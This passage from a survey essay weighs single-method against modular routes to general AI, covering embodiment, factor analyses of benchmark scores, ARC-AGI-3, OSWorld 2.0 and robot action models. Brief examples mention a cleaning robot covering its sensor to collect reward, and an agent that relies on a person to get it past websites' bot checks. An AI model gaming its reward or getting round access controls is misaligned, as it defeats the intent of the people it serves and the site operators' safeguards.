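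This seems right for a machine with unlimited computing. No real computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that even using the formula as a test is hard. An agent with unlimited computing doesn't need shortcuts, but a real robot has to recognise an obstacle in a fraction of a second on the hardware it carries. Specialised parts might be the most efficient way to do that. Because the formula ignores limits on time and hardware, it cannot help anyone decide between one core method and many parts.

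Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, weakened the link between a high score and a single principle. They pointed out that an agent could store AIXI's early actions in a look-up table, do anything afterwards, and still come as close to AIXI's score as one likes, provided the table is long enough. The table would be absurdly large, but the agent would have no core method. Legg and Hutter had already accepted such cases, since they cared how well an agent works, regardless of whether its method is clever.

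The score also depends on the language used to write the programs. Suppose the language in the toy case had chess as a built-in command, so that chess took 3 bits and the alternation game took 10. The chess program would then score 0.125 and the simple learner about 0.0009, although neither agent has changed. Leike and Hutter proved a general version of this. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the language is chosen to suit it, and AIXI itself can score close to the minimum in an unfavourable language. The languages in their proofs are contrived. Leike and Hutter would like to rule out such languages by finding a natural one, but they report that the one serious attempt failed.

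AIXI also effectively has no body. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original version as dualistic, meaning that it interacts with its environment from outside, so nothing that happens there can change the rule by which it acts. A real robot, by contrast, can fall and damage the computer that controls it.

Legg and Hutter do not infer a single route from the theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote, treats universal AI as the far end of a scale of machine intelligence. It describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger systems, new paradigms, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. Someone who accepts the formula could expect any of these routes to succeed.

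### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, judging by the history of AI, general methods that exploit computing are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but the gain over one research project is small, so researchers improve their systems by building in human knowledge of the problem. Over a slightly longer period the gain is enormous, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

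Sutton's conclusion is about what people build into a system, and has little bearing on how many parts the system should have. The writer Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, identifies two winning methods, search and learning. A system of six parts that all learned their jobs from data would be consistent with the lesson, whereas Cyc, a single enormous store of hand-written facts, is not. The essay supports the one-method view only if we also assume that dividing a system into parts is itself a piece of human knowledge and that learning would find a better division. That is plausible, but the essay's examples don't establish it.

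Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent most of his career at MIT, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity was still needed but had moved elsewhere. For example, the designers of image-recognition networks built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, makes a similar point in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). He traces the success of attention to the assumption that distant words in a sentence can affect each other.

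The figures in the DeepMind report give this objection some weight. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. On these estimates, better algorithms have contributed more than the falling cost of computing, which Sutton called the ultimate reason for his lesson. Most of the gain in efficiency came from many small improvements. Sutton could reply that these improvements reduced the computing that general methods need, without building in any knowledge of chess or grammar. That seems a fair defence of the lesson, but the core method still depends on a steady supply of other people's ideas as well as on scaling up.

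### Reward as the only goal

Sutton also co-wrote "Reward is enough" (2021) with Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. Their hypothesis is that a single goal in a rich environment demands many abilities, and that a good enough learner would acquire them while pursuing the goal. For example, a squirrel that wants as much food as possible has to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and deal with other squirrels. Researchers would therefore not need separate goals for perception, memory and language. The four do not promise that the learning would be fast.

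However, a rich environment is not enough. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. The reward must be obtainable only with the abilities one hopes to see. This is hard to arrange in practice. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when its sensor detects no dirt could cover the sensor.

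Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied directly in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022), where they argued that people and animals pursue conflicting goals, such as eating and staying safe, and that a single number hides the conflict. They also thought a powerful agent built to maximise one number would be dangerous. Ma and Narayanan, in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), broadly accept the hypothesis but add that the reward must reflect something of real value outside the system.

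"Reward is enough" supports a single objective, but that does not imply a single mechanism. Evolution comes close to having a single measure of success, reproduction, and it produced brains with a retina, a cerebellum and a hippocampus, which do very different jobs. A single objective could be the best way to produce a system with many parts.

### Minds made of parts

Minsky gave the best-known argument for many parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In his example of a child building a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder calls on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place, and these call on still simpler agents that see or move. None of them knows what a tower is. Minsky thought the parts had to be this simple because explaining a mind by a clever part inside it leaves the clever part unexplained. He also held that no single method or way of storing knowledge suits every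 problem, so a mind needs a great variety of both.

The point about simple parts is true of any mechanism, including a transformer, whose units only multiply and add. Minsky's disagreement with the one-method view is about variety. People who expect general intelligence from networks of separate agents, such as Eric Drexler with his AI services, rely on much the same idea. Minsky illustrated it at length but did not prove it. It looks weaker now that one network design can handle text, images and robot movements, though training may well produce specialised groups of units inside such a network.

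Brooks proposed a different division of the mind in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move and sense their surroundings well, and comparatively little time to go from those animals to people who reason and write. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part and that engineers should start with them. In one of his robots, the bottom layer prevented collisions, a layer above made the robot wander, and another made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensors directly to motors, and Brooks's team got it working before adding the next. Ma and Narayanan read Brooks as holding that perception and action were the only necessary components and that internal models of the world were merely an optimisation.

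The time evolution took is weak evidence about engineering, since engineers can work in a different order. LLMs wrote competent essays while household robots still struggled with laundry, so reasoning in words does not require a working body first. Brooks's supporters can answer that LLMs learned from people who had already done the moving and sensing, and that the trouble with laundry is what he predicted.

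LeCun's 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" contains the most detailed plan for a system of parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes a series of actions. A world model predicts what the actions would lead to, and a cost module calculates how bad the outcome would be. The actor then revises its proposal to improve the predicted outcome before the system acts. A short-term memory keeps track of states, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand. LeCun's current plan at AMI Labs still separates the part that models the world from the part that acts.

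LeCun's six modules count as fewer than six lines of work under the rule suggested earlier, which treats a line as separate only if it brings its own way of learning. The world model learns by prediction, and part of the cost module learns to anticipate future costs, but LeCun wanted the basic drives fixed by hand. He also intended to use gradient-based training, the kind backpropagation makes possible, for most of the system. Someone who holds the one-method view could accept much of this design.

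Listing what a mind must do is also different from listing its parts. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) argue in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* that LLMs need embodiment, symbol grounding (a link between words and the things they refer to), causal reasoning and memory. They describe these as general principles that do not depend on any particular algorithm. One network might provide all four, or memory alone might require several mechanisms. Advocates of the convergence view often infer that a system needs a memory module because it must remember, but that inference needs separate evidence.

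### Newell's complaint

Allen Newell, who helped found both AI and cognitive psychology, raised a different problem for the convergence view in 1973. In "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win", his comments on a set of papers at a psychology symposium, he admired the individual experiments but could not see their answers ever adding up to a theory of the mind. Psychologists kept discovering new effects and testing either-or questions about them, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. Newell suggested building complete models of how the mind controls its own processing, analysing one complex task such as chess in full, or writing a single program that could do many tasks. His later work on Soar, one of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, followed this advice.

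The same worry applies to machines. Three laboratories could separately build excellent modules for vision, memory and planning without anyone deciding what the combined system should do when the camera shows an empty table but the memory module has a cup recorded on it. Working out how to handle such conflicts may be harder than building the modules.

Newell was criticising theories, though, and engineers can succeed without one. They can connect parts and train them together until the system works, much as AlphaGo's makers combined search with neural networks. His argument therefore does not rule out separate lines of work converging, but it suggests that somebody has to design or train the whole. The people who join the parts will probably be interested in general intelligence, even though those who make them may not be.

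### Joining the senses

Spiegel thinks companies are combining the wrong things. He argues that a general intelligence must be able to solve physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot, and that symbols cannot fully represent these problems. Supporters of LLMs often cite an experiment in which researchers recovered the state of an Othello board from inside a network that had seen only lists of moves. Spiegel replies that Othello is a game of symbols that people can play with pen and paper, unlike a physical task such as sweeping a floor. He also reports that the network had learned shortcuts that do not hold in every game, such as treating one square as empty if its name had not appeared before another square's in the list.

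Spiegel thinks that adding images and actions to a language model does not solve the problem. Developers typically convert each kind of data into lists of numbers in a shared space, then convert them back with separate decoders. One picture can have many correct captions, and a robot can carry out one instruction with many different movements, so a simple match between them loses information. The decoders have to supply the missing details and may do so inconsistently. The division into text, images and actions also seems arbitrary to him, since people use the same eyes to read and to look at a tree. He would use one perception system for everything the agent sees, including writing, and one action system for producing text, handling objects and moving around. Specialised processing could then develop by itself.

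Spiegel rejects the convergence view as companies practise it and proposes something close to a single core, with a body. His criticism is strongest against systems built from separately trained parts. It is weaker against models trained on text and images together from the start, because these can learn connections their designers did not specify. He concedes that his own approach would be less efficient and might not be commercially viable. His conclusion also seems at odds with the rest of the essay, because he says the remaining task is to list the functions a mind needs and work out how to arrange them, which is roughly what LeCun did.

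### Whether intelligence needs a body

In their report on the August 2025 NeuroAI workshop, Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They argue that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents are people and animals, all of which have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of people.

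These examples prove that something with a body can be intelligent, but not that intelligence requires a body. Every agreed example of intelligence is also made of living cells and has to eat, yet few people conclude that an intelligent machine would need to eat. Showing that the body is the important feature would require comparing systems that differ only in whether they have one. Evolution provides no such comparison, because it works on organisms and every organism has a body. The examples also don't show that a body is enough for intelligence, since jellyfish have bodies but are not considered intelligent.

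It is also hard to get agreement on which systems count as general. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, observe that there is no accepted test for AGI, and they expect most careful researchers to remain unconvinced until a robot has coped with the real world for a long time. They may be right about what would convince people. But if people refuse to call a system general until it has a body, the lack of agreed examples without bodies reflects their standard rather than what such systems can do.

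Tan and Jaiswal also argue that a body is needed. They say a planner cannot choose a feasible route without understanding headroom and how much weight a floor can bear. They also say that any explanation of how we know a banana is ripe enough to eat depends on somebody having eaten bananas of a similar shade. That is true, but whoever judges the banana need not be the one who ate the others. People accept others' reports about poisonous mushrooms, and a machine could do the same with bananas.

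Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence does not require a body. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. All but prediction require grounding, by which they mean that symbols have consistent links to something outside themselves. An agent can get grounding from any environment that responds reliably to its actions, including a digital one. Their example is a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn a set sum of money by a deadline. A person follows its instructions and gets it past the checks that websites use to block bots.

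The example describes such an agent but assumes that a perfect version would succeed, which is the point in dispute. The agent also relies on the person's body whenever it asks them for help. Ma and Narayanan admit that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodied systems, because a rich enough digital world would be very hard to build.

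Part of this dispute is about what "embodied" means. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated creature in a simulated world as embodied. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in the physical world, though they also speak of virtual embodiment. Both sides think an agent has to act and deal with the consequences, but they differ over whether it also needs something like a body, with a shape and physical limits. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) holds that several kinds of evidence support the claim that human concepts are grounded in sensing and moving, but that no one has shown that a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent. This cautious position fits the evidence well. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly holds that embodiment is essential for understanding human intelligence, but that a general notion of intelligence should not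 depend on any particular body.

The workshop report also suggests that embodiment may be what takes a machine from "simulated" general intelligence, which LLMs may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. This can be tested only if the difference affects what the machine can do. Legg and Hutter made this point about understanding in their reply to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who produces perfect Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. They argued that a broad enough test will detect understanding if it affects performance in some situation, and that otherwise understanding has no bearing on what the machine can do.

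Fellous and colleagues mention possible differences, such as the fragility of language models to small changes in a task. Researchers could train two systems with equal data and computing, one of them through a body, until they did equally well on familiar problems, and then give both of them problems unlike anything in their training. If the embodied system did clearly better across many kinds of problem, "actual" would mean something measurable. Without a prediction like this, the contrast only defines the word.

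People with severe impairments provide some of the missing comparisons. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later graduated from college and wrote books. In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a child blind from early infancy who used words such as "look" and "see" sensibly and knew that they meant something different for sighted people. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) found that people born with missing or severely shortened arms recognised and anticipated other people's hand movements as well as anyone else. David Wechsler, who designed the most widely used adult intelligence tests, added non-verbal problems partly because the older tests underrated deaf people.

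Such cases count against any theory on which general intelligence requires a particular sense, or hands that can grasp things. They are much weaker evidence against the broader claim that it requires a body. Keller learned language through touch, when her teacher spelled words into her palm. Jean-Dominique Bauby, who dictated a memoir by blinking one eye after a stroke paralysed him, had already had more than forty years of ordinary movement. Even a child who has never been able to move still feels hunger and pain, and has a brain that evolved to control a body. Nobody has ever grown up without a body, so human cases can show how little of one is enough, but not whether a mind could do without one.

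## What test scores show about how general present models are

Developers and outside testers have run hundreds of language models on the same standard tests, called benchmarks. If the models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at programming and history, a single ability might explain all three. Psychologists have reasoned this way about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. He proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain the pattern.

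### How to extract a common factor

Suppose four imaginary models take three tests, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | History | General component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | −1.83 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | −0.77 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0.29 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 2.32 |

A researcher first puts the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, so the three have a total variance of 3. The researcher then finds that mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, but programming and history have a correlation of only 0.4 with each other.

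In principal component analysis, the researcher then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance.) Here the weights are 0.64 for mathematics and 0.54 for each of the others. The resulting sum, in the last column, has a variance of 2.35, or 78% of the total. The difference between programming and history accounts for another 20%, mostly because B is much better at programming than at history. Factor analysis is a related method that excludes variation unique to each test, so percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable.

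### One large factor and a small second one

In an early study of real models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed the test scores of 29 models and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that in their results comprehension, the largest factor, correlated with the other two and had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

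Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates, and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in studies of people. They had also expected four narrower factors, but found only one, which combined specialist knowledge with reading. They warn that their tests may have inflated the general factor, because none measured spatial ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

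Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, got a lower figure, with the general component accounting for about half the variance. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the more recent benchmarks from a collection of 39 and estimates missing scores from those of similar models. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separates models that are good at operating computers from those that are good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title.

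These studies disagree partly because they used different tests. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and that machines may need a different set.

Epoch AI also combines benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation behind it:

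expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units below it should score 12%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so the method can compare models that never took the same test. According to Epoch AI, the published index used 41 benchmarks by June 2026, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

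The index assumes a single dimension, so its existence is not evidence for one. The equation's fit is better evidence. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variance. But Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model, and some of the prediction errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

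### One ability, or several that improve together

A common factor in test scores has at least two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's essay calls "deep" and "contingent". If the explanation is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. If it is contingent, the abilities are separate, but developers pay for work on each because customers want all of them.

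Two explanations would fit the table of four models above. Model D might have better general ability, or its developer might have hired three teams, one for each test. Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for over a century. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests would correlate even without a general ability if each one drew on an overlapping sample of many small abilities.

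Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was nearly as high between different subjects (0.68) as within one subject (0.79). The passage of time makes these correlations look stronger, because a model from 2025 will rank above one from 2019 on almost any test, whatever the reason for the improvement. Krakauer (2026) tried to remove this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the general component accounted for 90% of the variance, and it still accounted for 77% after he subtracted the improvement expected from each model's release date.

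So the general factor isn't just a result of newer models being better. Differences in budget could still explain much of it, because companies release large, expensive models and small, cheap ones in the same month, and the expensive ones usually do better on everything.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning training arrived in September 2024. A second factor seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from broad recall. He concludes that language models are turning into something like a society of minds, which would fit the patchwork view. However, the 64% figure is based on only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

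When he removed the general component from the scores, the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24, which he also takes as a sign of specialisation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because his five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general component, so each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero. Five numbers that always add up to zero, and vary by similar amounts, have an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The positive correlations between the remainders for the two hardest reasoning tests, and between those for school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

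Epoch AI's essay treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if improvements in one area always carried over to others.

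The deep reading clearly supports the one-method view. The contingent reading supports the convergence view much less strongly, because developers could add each new ability by training the same network on more data. They would have to pay for each addition, however, so models would keep becoming more general only as long as someone funded the work.

Nearly all the models in these studies are transformers trained largely on text, so the results cannot show how a system built differently would perform. Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks. If all four imaginary models had scored zero on a test of remembering last week's conversation, the scores would have had no variance and the researcher would have had to leave the test out.

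### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, started from human abilities instead. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of factor analyses. They chose ten broad abilities, weighted each at 10%, and listed tasks for each that anyone can use to grade a model by hand.

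| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Most of the storage tasks, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day or a film watched last weekend, are easy for people. Hendrycks and colleagues call this uneven pattern "jagged". They think developers hide the gaps by using one ability to make up for another. For example, a model that can't store memories can reread a very long record of past conversations, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task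 needs weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a proper memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, so adding senses made the measured system more general. But under the counting rule suggested earlier, new kinds of data do not by themselves make a new line of work.

The total depends heavily on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable, and that a system with 90% overall but no memory storage would be badly impaired. They recommend reporting the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves evaluators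 to choose the weights, adapt the human tests and decide how to combine the scores.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against using a plain average of ability scores, because people with an extreme deficit in one ability usually have serious difficulties overall. It proposes a family of averages that can penalise weak abilities more heavily. A strict example is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero on that measure, so a very strict rule can hide real progress.

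The choice of abilities matters as much as their weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten abilities leave out six of the sixteen broad abilities in one version of the theory, including touch, smell and the control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives sensing and moving half of the total weight, so a perfect chatbot with no such skills would score 50%. Both choices depend on a judgement about what intelligence includes, so results on the first scale can't refute someone who thinks a body is essential and prefers the second.

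A deeper problem with borrowing the theory is that psychologists derived it from differences between people, so it may miss abilities that nearly everyone has and nobody thought to test. A machine could lack some of those abilities.

### Unfamiliar games

The most recent model scored in *A Definition of AGI* is GPT-5. Two benchmarks from 2026 are more informative about newer models because both require a model to act and deal with the results.

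ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and then reach the goal. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline results for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model can see of its earlier work.

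In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. Astra reached 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which used OpenAI-designed features that also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories.

Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this comparison is unfair because the earlier model's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. Memory within the game clearly mattered a lot. With its reasoning setting switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled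 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect when the company kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compressed its history.

It isn't obvious which harness is fairer to the model. The Provider Adapter may be closer to the human players' conditions, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies.

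Astra also learned efficiently. In the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games, and says it was wrong about the leading models. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

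### Long computer tasks

Office work looks much harder for these systems. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim, which involves reading a tutorial, finding the right amount on messy receipts, looking up employee details in an old report, and responding to an email that arrives halfway through. The agent can ask a simulated user questions.

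The best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Its average partial score, which includes credit for intermediate checkpoints (about 27 per task), was 54.8%. A gap between the two figures is expected, because an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, would complete only about a quarter of its tasks. The same model scored 83.5% on the older OSWorld-Verified, where tasks typically take a person a couple of minutes.

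The agents could click and write code well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. They still struggled with some tasks that people found easy. XLANG Lab and its collaborators conclude that progress depends less on larger models than on agents that can keep track of a whole task and catch their own mistakes. Their results show that the agents of June 2026 lacked these abilities, but not that more training of the same kind would fail to provide them. ARC Prize's mistaken expectation is a reason for caution.

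These figures also predate GPT-6 Astra, and later results may not be comparable because researchers run the benchmark differently. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent type commands as well as use the screen, whereas the main official baselines typically use only the screen. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on an offline subset of 82 tasks. A higher score in either paper would not by itself mean that the underlying model had improved.

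### What progress without a body implies

On ARC-AGI-3, a language model with no body explored an unfamiliar environment and learned from the consequences, using fewer actions than most people. This counts strongly against the claim that a system needs a body to do so. The result fits Ma and Narayanan's argument that a digital environment can provide grounding. It also meets part of the condition set out earlier for weakening the convergence view, since one model did something that was supposed to require extra parts.

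It meets only part of that condition. Astra learned by reinforcement as well as from text, so its success can't be credited to text prediction alone. The games also pause until the player moves, whereas a robot has to react as soon as a cup starts to slip. Tests of robots are separate evidence.

Lasting memory is the larger gap. In both harnesses, whatever Astra learned about a game stayed in its notes or its reasoning record, and its weights did not change. An OSWorld task takes a person only an hour or two. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent gets better at a job over several months, as a new employee would, so high scores on both would not show whether continual learning needs a separate method. Researchers could test this by running two copies of an agent in the same workplace for several months, one with notes alone and the other with weights that also change, and checking whether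 the second does better on work that is new to both.

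## Experiments that add senses and bodies

Adding cameras, microphones or arms to a model widens the range of things it can do, but it is harder to tell whether the model also becomes more general. The best sign is positive transfer, where training on one kind of task or data improves performance on another. A robot that learns to fold towels can do more than before, and it has also become more general if that training helps it fold shirts or answer a question about how cloth hangs.

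Robot experiments can test for three kinds of transfer: from text and pictures to action, from one robot to another, and from action to reasoning about problems that don't involve robots. People who think general intelligence requires a body need evidence of the third kind, because the first could occur even if a system had learned everything important from text and the robot only gave it a new way to use that knowledge.

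### From a picture and a sentence to a motor command

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of a vision-language-action model. The model comes from the company Physical Intelligence and has about 5 billion weights. Suppose someone asks a robot running this model to peel a cucumber. Up to four cameras supply images, each with a few earlier frames taken a second apart, so the model has a record of what just happened. A vision encoder turns the images into lists of numbers called visual tokens. The instruction becomes text tokens, and the robot's joint positions become tokens too. All of these go into a transformer from Gemma 3, a family of models that Google had trained on pictures and text. That training lets the transformer connect the word "peeler" with the right part of the picture.

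The model then has to produce a movement. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) output movements the way a chatbot outputs words. Its designers divided each part of a movement, such as the gripper's sideways motion, into 256 steps. If one command can move the gripper up to 10 cm left or right, each step covers less than a millimetre, and RT-2 would output "166" to move it 3 cm to the right. This needed hardly any change to the language model, but the largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

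In π0.7, a second, smaller transformer called the action expert handles this stage. It starts with random numbers for the next 50 commands and adjusts them in five rounds until they form a plausible movement. This technique, called flow matching, is also common in image generators. It suits tasks with several right answers. For example, a gripper can pass a cup on the left or the right, but a network that had learned the average of the two movements would knock the cup over. On most of the company's robots, 50 commands last one second, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new set.

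The model learns all this from recordings of robots at work. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded commands more likely, given the images and the instruction. Many of the recordings are poor, so Ai and colleagues label them with the robot's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, they trained eight versions of the model to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, with and without labels. The versions trained with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while those trained without labels could get worse.

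### Competition and synergy between kinds of data

Different kinds of data can get in each other's way when one network has to learn them all. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues measured this in "Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models" (2023). They trained models of many sizes on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech, code and descriptions of molecules, both separately and in pairs. The error of a model trained on a pair followed this equation:

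error on both = average error when trained separately − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

C is the synergy, the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure competition, which shrinks as the number of weights, N, and the amount of data, D, increase. The constants A, B, α and β differ from pair to pair. Suppose C is 0.10. If the competition terms add up to 0.25 in a small model, training on both kinds of data raises the error by 0.15. If they add up to 0.04 in a large model, training on both lowers the error by 0.06.

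For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that synergy would overtake competition at about 28 billion weights. They then trained a model with 30 billion, which did better than separate models. An experiment that finds no benefit from adding a sense may therefore just have used too small a network. The result also fits the one-method view, since enlarging the network solved the problem without any new component. But the equation describes prediction error, and a lower error on speech and text does not show that a model reasons better.

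The problem may be worse for robots, because they need models small enough to respond quickly. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025), a review of the field, lists conflicts between modalities among the main obstacles and notes that leading robot models have stayed below about 5 billion weights for speed.

DeepMind's Gato (2022) showed that a single network could learn many kinds of tasks, but it didn't show much transfer between them. Scott Reed and colleagues trained one transformer with 1.2 billion weights on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. They also gave a few examples of new tasks to smaller versions with different earlier training. Earlier training helped on some of these tasks but not on the Atari game Boxing, which looks unlike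 anything else in the data. Gato's abilities mostly depended on having seen examples of each task.

### From language to robots, and from one robot to another

There is better evidence for transfer from language to action. The RT-2 team tested versions of the same model on objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the robot's training data. A 5-billion-weight version trained only on robot data succeeded in 9% of trials. Success rose to 44% when the team started with a network already trained on text and pictures and kept some of that material in the later training. A 55-billion-weight version reached 63%. The first two versions had the same size and robot data, so the text and pictures must account for most of the difference between them.

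Danny Driess and colleagues found a similar result with PaLM-E (2023), another Google model. They fed images and robot sensor readings into a large language model, which wrote a plan for simpler controllers to follow. Training on images, text and several kinds of robot task together produced much better plans than training on one robot's task alone.

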